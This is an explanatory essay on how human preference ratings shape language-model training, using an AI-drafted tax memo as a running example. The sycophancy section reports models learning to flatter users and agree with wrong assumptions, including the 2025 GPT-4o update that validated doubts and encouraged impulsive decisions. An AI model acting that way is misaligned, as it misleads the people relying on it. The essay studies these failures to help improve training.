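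Reducing one of these biases can make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model using GRPO, with a length penalty subtracted from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone. The model also got fewer trivia questions right when it had to answer in its own words, though its multiple-choice accuracy held steady. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed, so the penalty caused the change. The same could happen to the memo if the easiest words to cut are the qualifications. Lamparth and colleagues also examined 30 published works on fixing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had gone rather than moved elsewhere. They recommend checking what the model writes after optimisation, and tracking length, confidence and flattery together.

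Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. Suppose the manufacturer's email says, "I assume the clock stops while we negotiate." A sycophantic memo accepts this, and raters who share the assumption will find nothing wrong with the memo. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy. For each pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, they convert the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into a difference in Bradley-Terry scores, then average the differences across all pairings. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and optimisation is gentle, a positive average means that training increases agreement.

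They average the differences, not the percentages, so strong verdicts count for a lot. Suppose the agreeing memo wins nine pairings with 60% of the votes each and loses the tenth with 1%. The nine wins contribute 0.41 each and the loss contributes −4.6, so the average is slightly negative and training favours the correction. A few near-unanimous verdicts from people who know the rule can outweigh many mild preferences from people who don't. This may no longer hold under strong optimisation, because a handful of agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can then dominate.

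Shapira and colleagues tested how common the problem is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts but reduced it on the rest, which were the majority, so preference training doesn't always push towards flattery.

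The most public failure came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

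OpenAI had some warning. Its automatic tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some of its expert testers said that the behaviour felt slightly off, without naming sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision. The testers' unease was tacit knowledge, which the company had no way to weigh against numbers. Thumbs-up clicks come from the person the model is flattering, so this case was a harsher test of preference ratings than paid comparisons by a third party. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters who judge answers to their own prompts produce more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

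Raters also tend to prefer familiar-sounding answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, meaning the one to which a pretrained model gave a higher probability. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of this preference may be justified, since familiar wording can be easier to follow and equally correct answers may not be equally clear.

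Zhang and colleagues show that when several answers are equally good, training on such a preference makes the model's probabilities proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1 + α/β, where α is the weight on typicality and β is again the penalty on drift. Suppose 60% of a model's memos originally open with a summary of the facts, 40% open with an instruction to the client, and both openings work equally well. With a power of 5, the share that open with the facts rises to 88% and the share that open with an instruction falls to 12%, although no rater thought the instruction was a worse opening.

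The narrowing is partly reversible. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers and the probability of each, the creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer directly. Training also doesn't always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. It also links preference training to a loss of diversity.

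### The case for comparisons

Developers use comparisons despite these drawbacks mainly because choosing between two memos takes a lawyer far less time than writing one or explaining what is wrong with it. According to Lambert, a typical contract for human data still costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away while the developer and the supplier work out what they want.

Comparisons also tolerate random mistakes. In one version of their experiment, Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the preference labels, and the improvement still followed much the same curve. Careless clicks largely cancel out in a big enough dataset. Lay raters' failure to notice the missing deadline does not, because they all err in the same direction.

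Developers shouldn't assume that switching from scores to comparisons will make their data more reliable, though this is another common argument for comparisons. The reasoning is that one rater's 7 may be another's 5 even when both would choose the same memo. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested the argument by having the same 33 people judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot answers both ways. Two raters made the same choice 59% of the time when they compared answers directly, and 54% of the time when their choices were worked out from separate scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was nearly the same, at 0.40 and 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Individual raters' scores matched their own direct choices only 60% of the time. The raters were computer science students with deliberately loose instructions, so specialists with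 a clear brief might do better.

Changing the raters should help more. If 95% of tax lawyers prefer draft B, its reward is about 2.9 higher than draft A's, and training pushes firmly towards including the deadline. This solves the competence problem to the extent that the lawyers agree with one another, provided they have time to open the assessment letter. A hurried expert may rely on the same surface features as everyone else. The click also doesn't record what was wrong with draft A, which a written comment could explain in a sentence.

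Tools can supply some of the missing checking. Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, a technical report from the University of Cambridge, let AI annotators search the web and run code before they chose between two answers. This was meant to improve their choices on long factual answers, mathematics and programming, where an annotator working from the text alone often goes wrong. The tools often improved performance, but not always. For the memo, such an annotator could look up the time limit for tax appeals and count the days from the date on the letter, but only if it thought to check for a deadline.

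Findeis also developed a way to recover some of the lost reasons. A language model reads a set of comparisons and proposes written principles that might explain them, such as a preference for longer answers. The method then tests how well those principles reproduce the raters' choices. This can expose a bias before anyone trains on the data and show where expert and non-expert raters reward different things. The principles are still guesses about why raters chose as they did. If lawyers consistently prefer memos with a deadline in the first line, the method can detect that pattern, but it can't determine whether they care about the date, its position or the instruction that comes with it.

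## Who the expert raters are and how far they agree

A developer that wants tax lawyers to rate its model's memos will probably go through a broker. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI recruit professionals and sell their work to AI companies. For *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who do this work. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees.

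The brokers use the word "expert" loosely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. A new law graduate may know the rule on tax appeals but have no experience with clients who miss a deadline. Raters also end up judging work outside their own field. A journalist whom Nieman Lab interviewed earned mostly $17 to $20 an hour rating chatbot answers for the platform Outlier. Checking cover letters suited her skills, but many of the conversations turned to mathematics or health.

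Advertised pay varies widely between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiles from platforms' public listings, gives each platform's median hourly rate on 4 December 2026. These medians ranged from $20 to $141 for law and from $37 to $180 for medicine and nursing. Some of the gap arises because platforms hire in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the medians for law, medicine and finance together ranged from $24 to $300. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. None of these figures shows what people actually earn, because they leave out unpaid time spent waiting for tasks.

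In the gold-model experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. If a tax lawyer needs fifteen minutes to compare two memos properly, 2,000 comparisons take 500 hours. Those hours cost about $70,000 at $141 an hour, before the broker's fee, or $10,000 at $20 an hour. Raters hired at the lower rate may never have practised tax law, so the developer should check how many have.

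Experts do more than rate answers. Some of the workers Dzieza interviewed write rubrics, while others grade those rubrics, use them to grade answers, or write an ideal answer and explain each step they took to reach it. OpenAI's Stagecraft project asks specialists to invent realistic tasks from their own occupations, such as soil science or commercial flying. The project involves 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). Handshake AI reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it a third time.

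The brokers watch the workers closely. Applicants to Mercor have a video interview with an AI, and those who get a job must install time-tracking software. The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026) adds that a small percentage of applicants have to share their screens. Monitoring can catch people who aren't working, but the broker needs another tax lawyer to catch one who overlooked a filing deadline. It may even make careful work harder. Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said that as projects went on, the demands grew while pay and the time allowed per task shrank. One retail expert's target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, and a tax lawyer under similar pressure might not open the assessment letter.

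### Raters who use AI, and raters with mixed motives

Some raters have used a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published in September by the news site 404 Media, that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for this. Cox had internal documents and spoke to three contractors, one of whom said that people use AI "all the time". Another admitted using it and shared what looked like a termination letter. Mercor, which had employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

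The people who check the contractors' work have few tools for catching AI use. They may not use AI-detection software, which their instructions call unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work that arrives suspiciously fast. These checks probably catch careless cheats more often than careful ones. Cox doesn't estimate how common this cheating is.

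It's also unclear how far this extends to specialists. An earlier report, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes contractors doing general work. They read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and critique several replies. But Dzieza's retail expert, whose job was to write tasks that a model would fail, turned off her tracking software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to do it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI.

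If a lawyer hired to compare two tax memos pastes them into a chatbot and picks the one it rates higher, the developer pays for her expertise but gets the chatbot's rating. The usual quality check, which measures how often raters agree, may not reveal this, because five raters who consult the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly. An unusually high rate of agreement can therefore be a bad sign.

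Some raters also don't want the model to improve. One contractor told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst output. A few such raters do limited damage. Suppose 95% of honest tax lawyers prefer the memo with the deadline, which gives it a reward 2.9 higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. If one rater in twenty always picks the worse memo, the better memo's share of the votes falls to about 90% and its reward advantage to about 2.2, so training still favours it, but less strongly.

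A lawyer could do more harm by quietly keeping her best insights to herself and giving competent, unremarkable feedback, and no reviewer would know. She may have reason to, because many of these workers believe they are training their own replacements. A contractor on the OpenAI project told Business Insider (*Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, 2026) that everyone there was aware of it, and a documentary-maker whom Dzieza quotes compared the work to digging his own grave. But she also wants to keep the job, and Mercor says many of its experts feel a responsibility to make the models accurate. Some people never join. The science journalist John Horgan, in *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), calls an invitation from Mercor a moral dilemma. Nobody knows how much these motives affect the data, but they do affect whose standards end up in it.

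### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Qualified raters who do the work themselves can still disagree, and in mental health they disagree a lot. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to judge how AI models reply to people in distress. The researchers wrote the prompts, varying how severe the symptoms were and how openly the person described them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts, giving 360 replies.

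The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scoring guide, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then worked alone, scoring all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight criteria without knowing which model had written which reply. This produced 1,080 annotations, one per psychiatrist per reply, containing 8,640 scores in total. Afterwards the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

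Their main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). In the version they used, it is

ICC = V_replies / (V_replies + V_raters + V_rest)

V_replies is the variance from real differences between the replies. V_raters is the variance from some raters being harsher overall than others, and V_rest is the variance from everything else, including slips and disagreements about particular replies. An ICC of 1 would mean that any psychiatrist's score could replace another's. An ICC near 0 would mean that a score gives almost no information about the reply. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

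They also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is the typical disagreement between scores for the same reply, and D_expected is what it would be if all the scores were shuffled among the replies. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than shuffling gives 0. Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.67.

| Criterion | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
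|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

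The single-rater ICCs are all poor. Even for correctness, which sounds like a matter of fact, the ICC was only 0.204. When the researchers pooled all the criteria, it was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies.

The psychiatrists disagreed widely on the most dangerous subjects. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on replies about ADHD, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The figure for replies that risked supporting self-harm was 0.566. The paper's abstract calls suicide and self-harm the category with the greatest divergence, but in the paper's breakdown the figure is very slightly higher for replies that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602. The differences between subjects are small compared with the disagreement found on all of them.

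The interviews suggested that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities. One put safety first and asked whether each reply could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure because the user might close the chat and never try again. The third stressed cultural context, since a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot knows very little about who is reading.

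The psychiatrists disagreed most over boundaries, the criterion on how clearly a reply sets out the AI's limits. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Hardly any did, so 332 of the 360 replies got a 2. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help, and gave an average score of 3.8. A psychiatrist could reasonably hold either view.

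Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha on this criterion to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. That reading is wrong, or at least unnecessary, because alpha can also be negative when raters have different standards but don't rank replies in opposite order. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, their scores for the same reply always differ, but about half of all pairs would match after shuffling, so alpha is around −1. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, which means that on average the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little. The paper also points out that when the safety-first psychiatrist gave a 4, the culture-focused one gave a 2 in 96% of cases, but the culture-focused psychiatrist gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

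### What an average hides

When raters disagree, developers usually average their scores. Of the two law partners from earlier, one wants a memo to simply tell the client to file, and the other wants it to leave the choice to the client. Suppose they each score three memos out of 5.

| Memo | Partner who wants an instruction | Partner who wants options | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders the client to file now | 5 | 1 | 3 |
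| Sets out the options evenly | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Hints that filing might be wise | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each of the first two memos is excellent by one partner's standard and unacceptable by the other's, while the third is mediocre by both. All three have the same average score, so GRPO would give each an advantage of zero and the model would learn nothing from them. If a fourth memo is added that is slightly better written but as vague as the third, and both partners give it 3.5, its advantage is +1.73 and the others' are −0.58. Training then moves the model towards the fourth memo and away from the first two, each of which one partner thought excellent.

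Averaging works well when the raters share a standard, because their careless mistakes largely cancel out. It also does little harm if one rater is stricter, provided that everyone rates every memo. But when the raters want different things, the average is a standard that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues rightly call averaging a policy choice, though it is often made unintentionally. On some of the projects Dzieza describes, workers rush to claim tasks within minutes of a Slack message. If partners who favour instructions happen to be free that evening, their standard gets more weight.

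### How much three psychiatrists can prove

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, and the study does show that at least one carefully run panel of experts disagreed too much for its averages to be trustworthy. They also say that the disagreement is principled and that better calibration couldn't resolve it, but the evidence for these claims is thinner.

The study's biggest gap is that it had only one psychiatrist for each philosophy. If philosophy explains the scores, two safety-first psychiatrists should agree with each other much more than either agrees with a culture-focused colleague. Three people can't show this, because one person's habits can't be distinguished from the effects of their philosophy. No one scored the same reply twice either, so the study can't separate differences in principle from inconsistency, such as a psychiatrist giving a reply 4 on Monday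 and 2 on Friday. The psychiatrists explained their scores in interviews afterwards, and experts' explanations don't always match their scores.

The paper is also inconsistent about how its harm criteria are scored, which affects its portrait of the culture-focused psychiatrist but not the conflict over boundaries. According to the method section, 5 is the best score on every criterion. According to the results section, higher scores on the two harm criteria mean more harm, and this psychiatrist's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 are signs of a stern view. If the method section is right, those averages mean that the psychiatrist thought almost every reply was nearly harmless. If the results section is right, the overall averages, which the researchers use to rank the three raters from lenient to strict, mix scales that run in opposite directions.

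The ICC also depends on how much the replies vary in quality. Four mainstream chatbots answering similar prompts may produce replies of fairly similar quality, which makes V_replies small. Even modest differences between raters then lower the ICC. The psychiatrists' typical deviation of about half a point on a five-point scale is less alarming than an ICC of 0.2. For GRPO, though, the ICC is arguably the relevant figure, because training depends on distinguishing between several similar drafts from one model.

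The psychiatrists judged single replies to people they knew nothing about. One of them said that a reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, and that each rater might imagine a different patient. Some of the disagreement therefore came from missing facts, and telling the raters, for example, that the user was nineteen and lived alone might have removed it. A tax lawyer who has the assessment letter needs to guess less. Psychiatrists also disagree when no AI is involved. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, in which clinicians' agreement on diagnoses ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder. Agreement could well be higher in other professions.

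They give three reasons against more discussion among raters: the raters had already calibrated, their differences came from values and not misunderstanding, and there may be no correct answer to find. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." But if the scoring guide for the criterion with the worst agreement had told raters to mark whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, all three would probably have given the same answer nearly every time. They would still have disagreed about how much the statement matters, and somebody would have had to decide, but that dispute would have been much smaller and clearer than the one the scores recorded.

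### When expert judgement deserves trust

The level of agreement among experts doesn't establish whether any of them is right. Daniel Kahneman is known for studying errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse in a neonatal ward can sense that a baby has an infection before the test results arrive, because sick babies look different and she soon learns whether she was right. People who pick individual shares or forecast distant political events rarely have such cues. In both kinds of work, an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition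 is right.

Bad feedback can teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he infected them because he didn't wash his hands between patients. His colleagues might still have agreed with every prediction, which would have produced a high inter-rater coefficient.

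Kahneman and Klein add that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. A tax lawyer knows what happens to a late appeal because tribunals apply the rule and she hears the result. She has much less chance to learn whether blunt memos serve clients better than balanced ones, because she never sees what the same client would have done with the other memo. A developer therefore has good reason to trust her on the deadline, but when she and her partner disagree about tone, neither has had the feedback that would show who is right.

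Psychiatrists get useful feedback on whether a patient keeps coming back, but almost none on whether a particular sentence to a stranger prevented a suicide. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide only marginally better than chance, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict wide disagreement about those replies. Some of that disagreement is surely a clash of legitimate philosophies. But with feedback this poor, a psychiatrist can hold a philosophy for a whole career without it ever being tested, and some of the experts may be mistaken about what helps.

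### Comparing instead of scoring

Schools have long had the same problem with essays, since some teachers mark harder than others. One response is comparative judgement, which grew out of Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. Many teachers compare pairs of essays and pick the better one in each pair, and a formula like Bradley and Terry's uses their choices to place the essays on a scale. A harsh marker and a generous one can both pick the same essay, so differences in severity don't affect the scale.

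*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert et al., 2019) combined 49 comparative judgement assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. These reliabilities look far better than the psychiatrists', though some published ones are too high. Bramley (2015) showed by simulation that when software chooses pairs adaptively to match pieces of similar quality, the usual reliability statistic can be high even if the judges choose at random.

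The gap between teachers and psychiatrists is also smaller than it looks. Comparative judgement pools many verdicts on each essay, whereas an ICC of 0.269 describes one psychiatrist working alone. The standard formula for pooling k raters is

R_k = k·R / (1 + (k − 1)·R)

where R is the reliability of one rater. With R = 0.269 and three raters, this gives 0.525, which is exactly the pooled figure that Jafari and colleagues report. Seven psychiatrists would reach 0.72, well within the range of the essay assessments. For boundaries it would take 27. Jafari and colleagues say that larger pools can't resolve the disagreement, and in one sense that's true, because the philosophies would still conflict. But a larger pool would make the average stable. Another seven psychiatrists with a similar mix of views would produce much the same scores, and the developer would have a dependable measure of a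 compromise.

Comparisons would probably have helped with boundaries, where one psychiatrist gave nearly everything a 2. Having to choose between two of those replies would have revealed a preference that the scores hid. With other criteria, a developer can get part of the benefit from ordinary scores by measuring each one against the rater's own average. Working out choices from separate scores also removes differences in severity, which may explain why Dsouza and Kovatchev's students agreed almost as well when the researchers did this. Comparisons don't remove differences in values, so the psychiatrists will still choose differently between a warm reply and one with a clear disclaimer. Even in GDPval, a benchmark covered later, professionals grading the kind of work they do themselves agreed only 71% of the time.

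### Alternatives to averaging

A developer could train a separate reward model for each school of thought. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to declare their clinical framework before they start rating, so that every score is labeled. A law firm could then use a model trained on ratings from partners who like flat instructions, and a crisis line could use one trained on ratings from psychiatrists who put safety first. This suits products with a known purpose. The developer of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user will be in crisis or just curious, and would still have to pick a default. Splitting the data is also expensive. If each reward model needs at least 2,000 comparisons, three schools need at least 6,000, or about $210,000 of lawyers' time at the earlier rate. The labels are also only useful if experts rate in line with the frameworks they declare.

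Panels are better at catching mistakes. Suppose two lawyers score a memo separately, one giving it 8 and the other 3, and then discuss it. If the first lawyer overlooked a missing deadline, they will quickly agree on a low score. If they disagree about tone, the discussion may last half an hour and end with the junior lawyer giving way, which is the false consensus that Jafari and colleagues fear. Keeping the scores from before and after the discussion would help, since a change made for a stated reason, such as the missing deadline, is more credible than one without. At $141 an hour, a half-hour discussion among three lawyers costs about $210 per memo, so a developer would probably reserve panels for the memos whose first scores differ most.

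The remaining option is to predict the whole spread of verdicts. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a comment as toxic or acceptable. The user then specifies a jury, for instance one with more members of groups targeted by online abuse, and the model predicts its verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. For the memos, such a model could learn that partners split between scores of 5 and 1 on an order to file now, but all give a vague hint a 3.

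Reinforcement learning still needs one number for each memo, so the developer has to choose a rule for turning the spread of predicted scores into a reward. Rewarding the lowest predicted score would favour the vague memo, which nobody hates. Rewarding the highest would favour the two memos that somebody loves, along with anything admired by one partner with unusual taste. Having to write down a rule at least makes the developer aware of this choice. The method also needs several experts to rate the same outputs, which many preference datasets lack. Gordon and colleagues used a large pool of ordinary raters and short online comments, whereas ratings from only three psychiatrists would give a model very little to learn from.

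When a predicted spread suggests that experts will disagree sharply about a reply, the system can respond more cautiously or pass the case to a person. This use is simpler because it doesn't require a rule for combining scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend it, and suggest keeping ordinary averages for criteria on which raters agree well enough, though none of their own eight criteria would qualify by the thresholds they cite for a single rater. They also ask developers to publish agreement figures, which major RLHF papers rarely report. These figures are easy to calculate once two experts have rated the same work. Without them, a buyer can't tell whether a model that "lawyers preferred" reflects a shared professional standard or the tastes of the particular lawyers who rated it.

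## Drawing out standards that experts do not state

Suppose the developer settles on one experienced tax lawyer and wants its model to learn her standard for advice memos. It first asks her what a good memo needs, and she says it should state the deadline, explain the rule in plain English and recommend a course of action. The next draft does all of this, but she rejects it because the deadline appears on the second page, after four paragraphs in favour of negotiating. Her list was accurate but left out some of what she judges by, such as where the deadline appears.

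AI researchers met this problem long before language models. Many AI applications of the 1970s and 1980s were expert systems, programs that reasoned from a specialist's knowledge, typically written as if-then rules. Some could diagnose an infectious disease from its symptoms. Knowledge engineers interviewed the specialists and turned their answers into rules. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, listed acquiring this knowledge among the important problems in building such systems, and the difficulty became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls it the main reason these systems never became ubiquitous.

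Interviews with experts did draw out a lot of knowledge. Feigenbaum's *Tiger in a Cage* (1993) described expert systems as often performing at a world-class level in narrow areas. But the usual method assumed that the knowledge already existed and that some expert could articulate it, as Stefik and Conway pointed out in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge* (1982). In work published in 1989, Gruber tried to rely less on this assumption by having a program follow an expert through a task and then ask for the reasons behind each decision. One experiment used the program to interview a cardiac surgeon about treating a patient with signs of heart disease.

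Language models can read ordinary prose, so nobody has to turn the lawyer's answers into code. This removes part of the bottleneck, but she still has to know what to tell the models.

### When stated criteria lower accuracy

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested how much an expert's own account of a standard helps a model to apply it. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. The six dimensions they scored were technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. Each expert also filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and the reasons for their scores on some example proposals.

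The researchers then tried to make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model predict each expert's scores on other proposals. They put a few scored examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on scored examples, or edited it. Editing directly changes selected parts of a model and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Researchers mostly use it to change facts a model has stored. The table gives simple averages of the results for the nine experts.

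| What the model received | Exact matches with the expert's score |
|---|---|
| Description of the dimension only | 16.1% |
| Scored examples in the prompt | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning on scored examples | 33.3% |
| Editing, with the expert's background | 29.4% |
| Editing, with background and stated criteria | 26.3% |
| Editing, with background, criteria and reasons | 24.3% |

Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one and raised it for one. Most of the drops were between 0.8 and 4.3 percentage points, but one was 13.3. The pattern is probably not luck, because if the criteria had no real effect, at least seven of the eight changes would be drops only about 3.5% of the time. Even with the criteria, the edited model beat the unadapted one for every expert. Scored examples in the prompt, by contrast, raised accuracy for all nine.

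Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied on tacit knowledge, which their written criteria couldn't capture. The lawyer's list would be a mild case of this. Even a correct list may not settle the verdict, because criteria often don't specify what to do when they conflict, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out.

But the experts also wrote their criteria after they had finished scoring, so they may have described how they thought they should score, or how they would score now. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. By the study's measure, the experts predicted their own earlier scores only slightly better than the fine-tuned model did, though this comparison is rough because the percentages are consistent with a sample of just eight scores. Criteria made up after the scoring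 could explain why adding criteria made editing worse. Unstable scores don't explain it, since they would limit the accuracy of every method.

Exact matching also treats a miss by one point like a miss by three, so it does not show how far off the predictions were. For example, it does not show that editing cut the share of predictions at least two points off from 54.3% to 41.6%. But the experts were never more than one point from their own earlier scores, so the model fell much further short of them than the accuracy figures suggest.

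Averaged over experts and editing steps, accuracy was 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness, which is worse than random guessing on any ordinary rating scale. A model that far below chance is probably using a different part of the scale from the experts, for instance by giving nearly every proposal a high score. This is a simpler problem than a lack of tacit knowledge, and a few scored examples could correct it. That may be why much of the gain came from the first example used in editing, which raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%. The best result, after six examples, was only 25.4%.

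The remaining possible explanations are the small model and the editing technique. Lin and colleagues tested stated criteria only through editing, so the study does not show what a stronger model would do with the same criteria in its prompt.

### Inferring a standard from an expert's work

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) studied how to reply to a young pupil who has just made a mistake in maths. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and written up their method as a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-4o, 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and had it write its own guide to how the experts think. They put both guides in GPT-4o's prompt for the tutoring task.

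GPT-4o then wrote replies to new mistakes. On a ten-point scale, the interview guide raised the quality of the replies by 0.47 compared with no guide, and the inferred guide raised it by 0.72. The tutors' stated method therefore helped, unlike the criteria in the business study. The researchers also gave the guides to people who had never tutored maths. Without a guide, these novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the interview guide they scored 0.43 below, and with the inferred guide they were level.

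Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell, but the details suggest a more modest conclusion. The inferred guide mainly made replies more caring than the interview guide did, and its advantage in usefulness was not statistically significant in either test. One of its eight steps is to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of the replies that novices wrote with it opened with something like "Good try". The interviewed tutors had mentioned encouragement too, but the guide based on their interviews lists it among ten possible strategies. The tutors had therefore put this knowledge into words, but the interview guide did not convey how much weight to give it.

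GPT-4o also did most of the scoring. Its scores followed those of eight experienced tutors more closely on caring (a correlation of 0.79) than on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The guide's second step calls for warmth, so a model that awards points for warmth may overrate the guide.

The result also depends on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, the inferred guide did worse than the interview guide and no better than no guide. Inferring a standard from cases seems to need a capable model. But the weak model's better results with what the experts had said also count against a simple version of the small-model explanation for the business study.

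For the tax lawyer, the equivalent would be to give a model 300 pairs of memos, each with one by a trainee and one by her, and ask what she does differently. The model would surely detect that her memos put the deadline first. Whether it would also infer when she makes an exception depends on how many exceptions the pairs contain.

### Probing an expert in conversation

A good interviewer can ask an expert about exceptions. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) describes a method in which a questioner talks an expert through individual judgments. The method is meant to address what psychologists call the expert blind spot. After years of practice, experts skip steps that have become automatic, without noticing. The questioner should know enough to follow the expert's reasoning, but not so much that they skip the same steps.

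The two people talk without a script instead of writing, because experts who write tend to leave out their false starts. When the expert finishes a piece of reasoning, the questioner may change one of its assumptions and ask what would follow. The tax lawyer might explain that she puts the deadline first because the client has nineteen days left. The questioner could ask whether she would still do so if the client had its own legal department. If she says no, she has revealed that her rule depends on who will read the memo, a condition that was not on her list.

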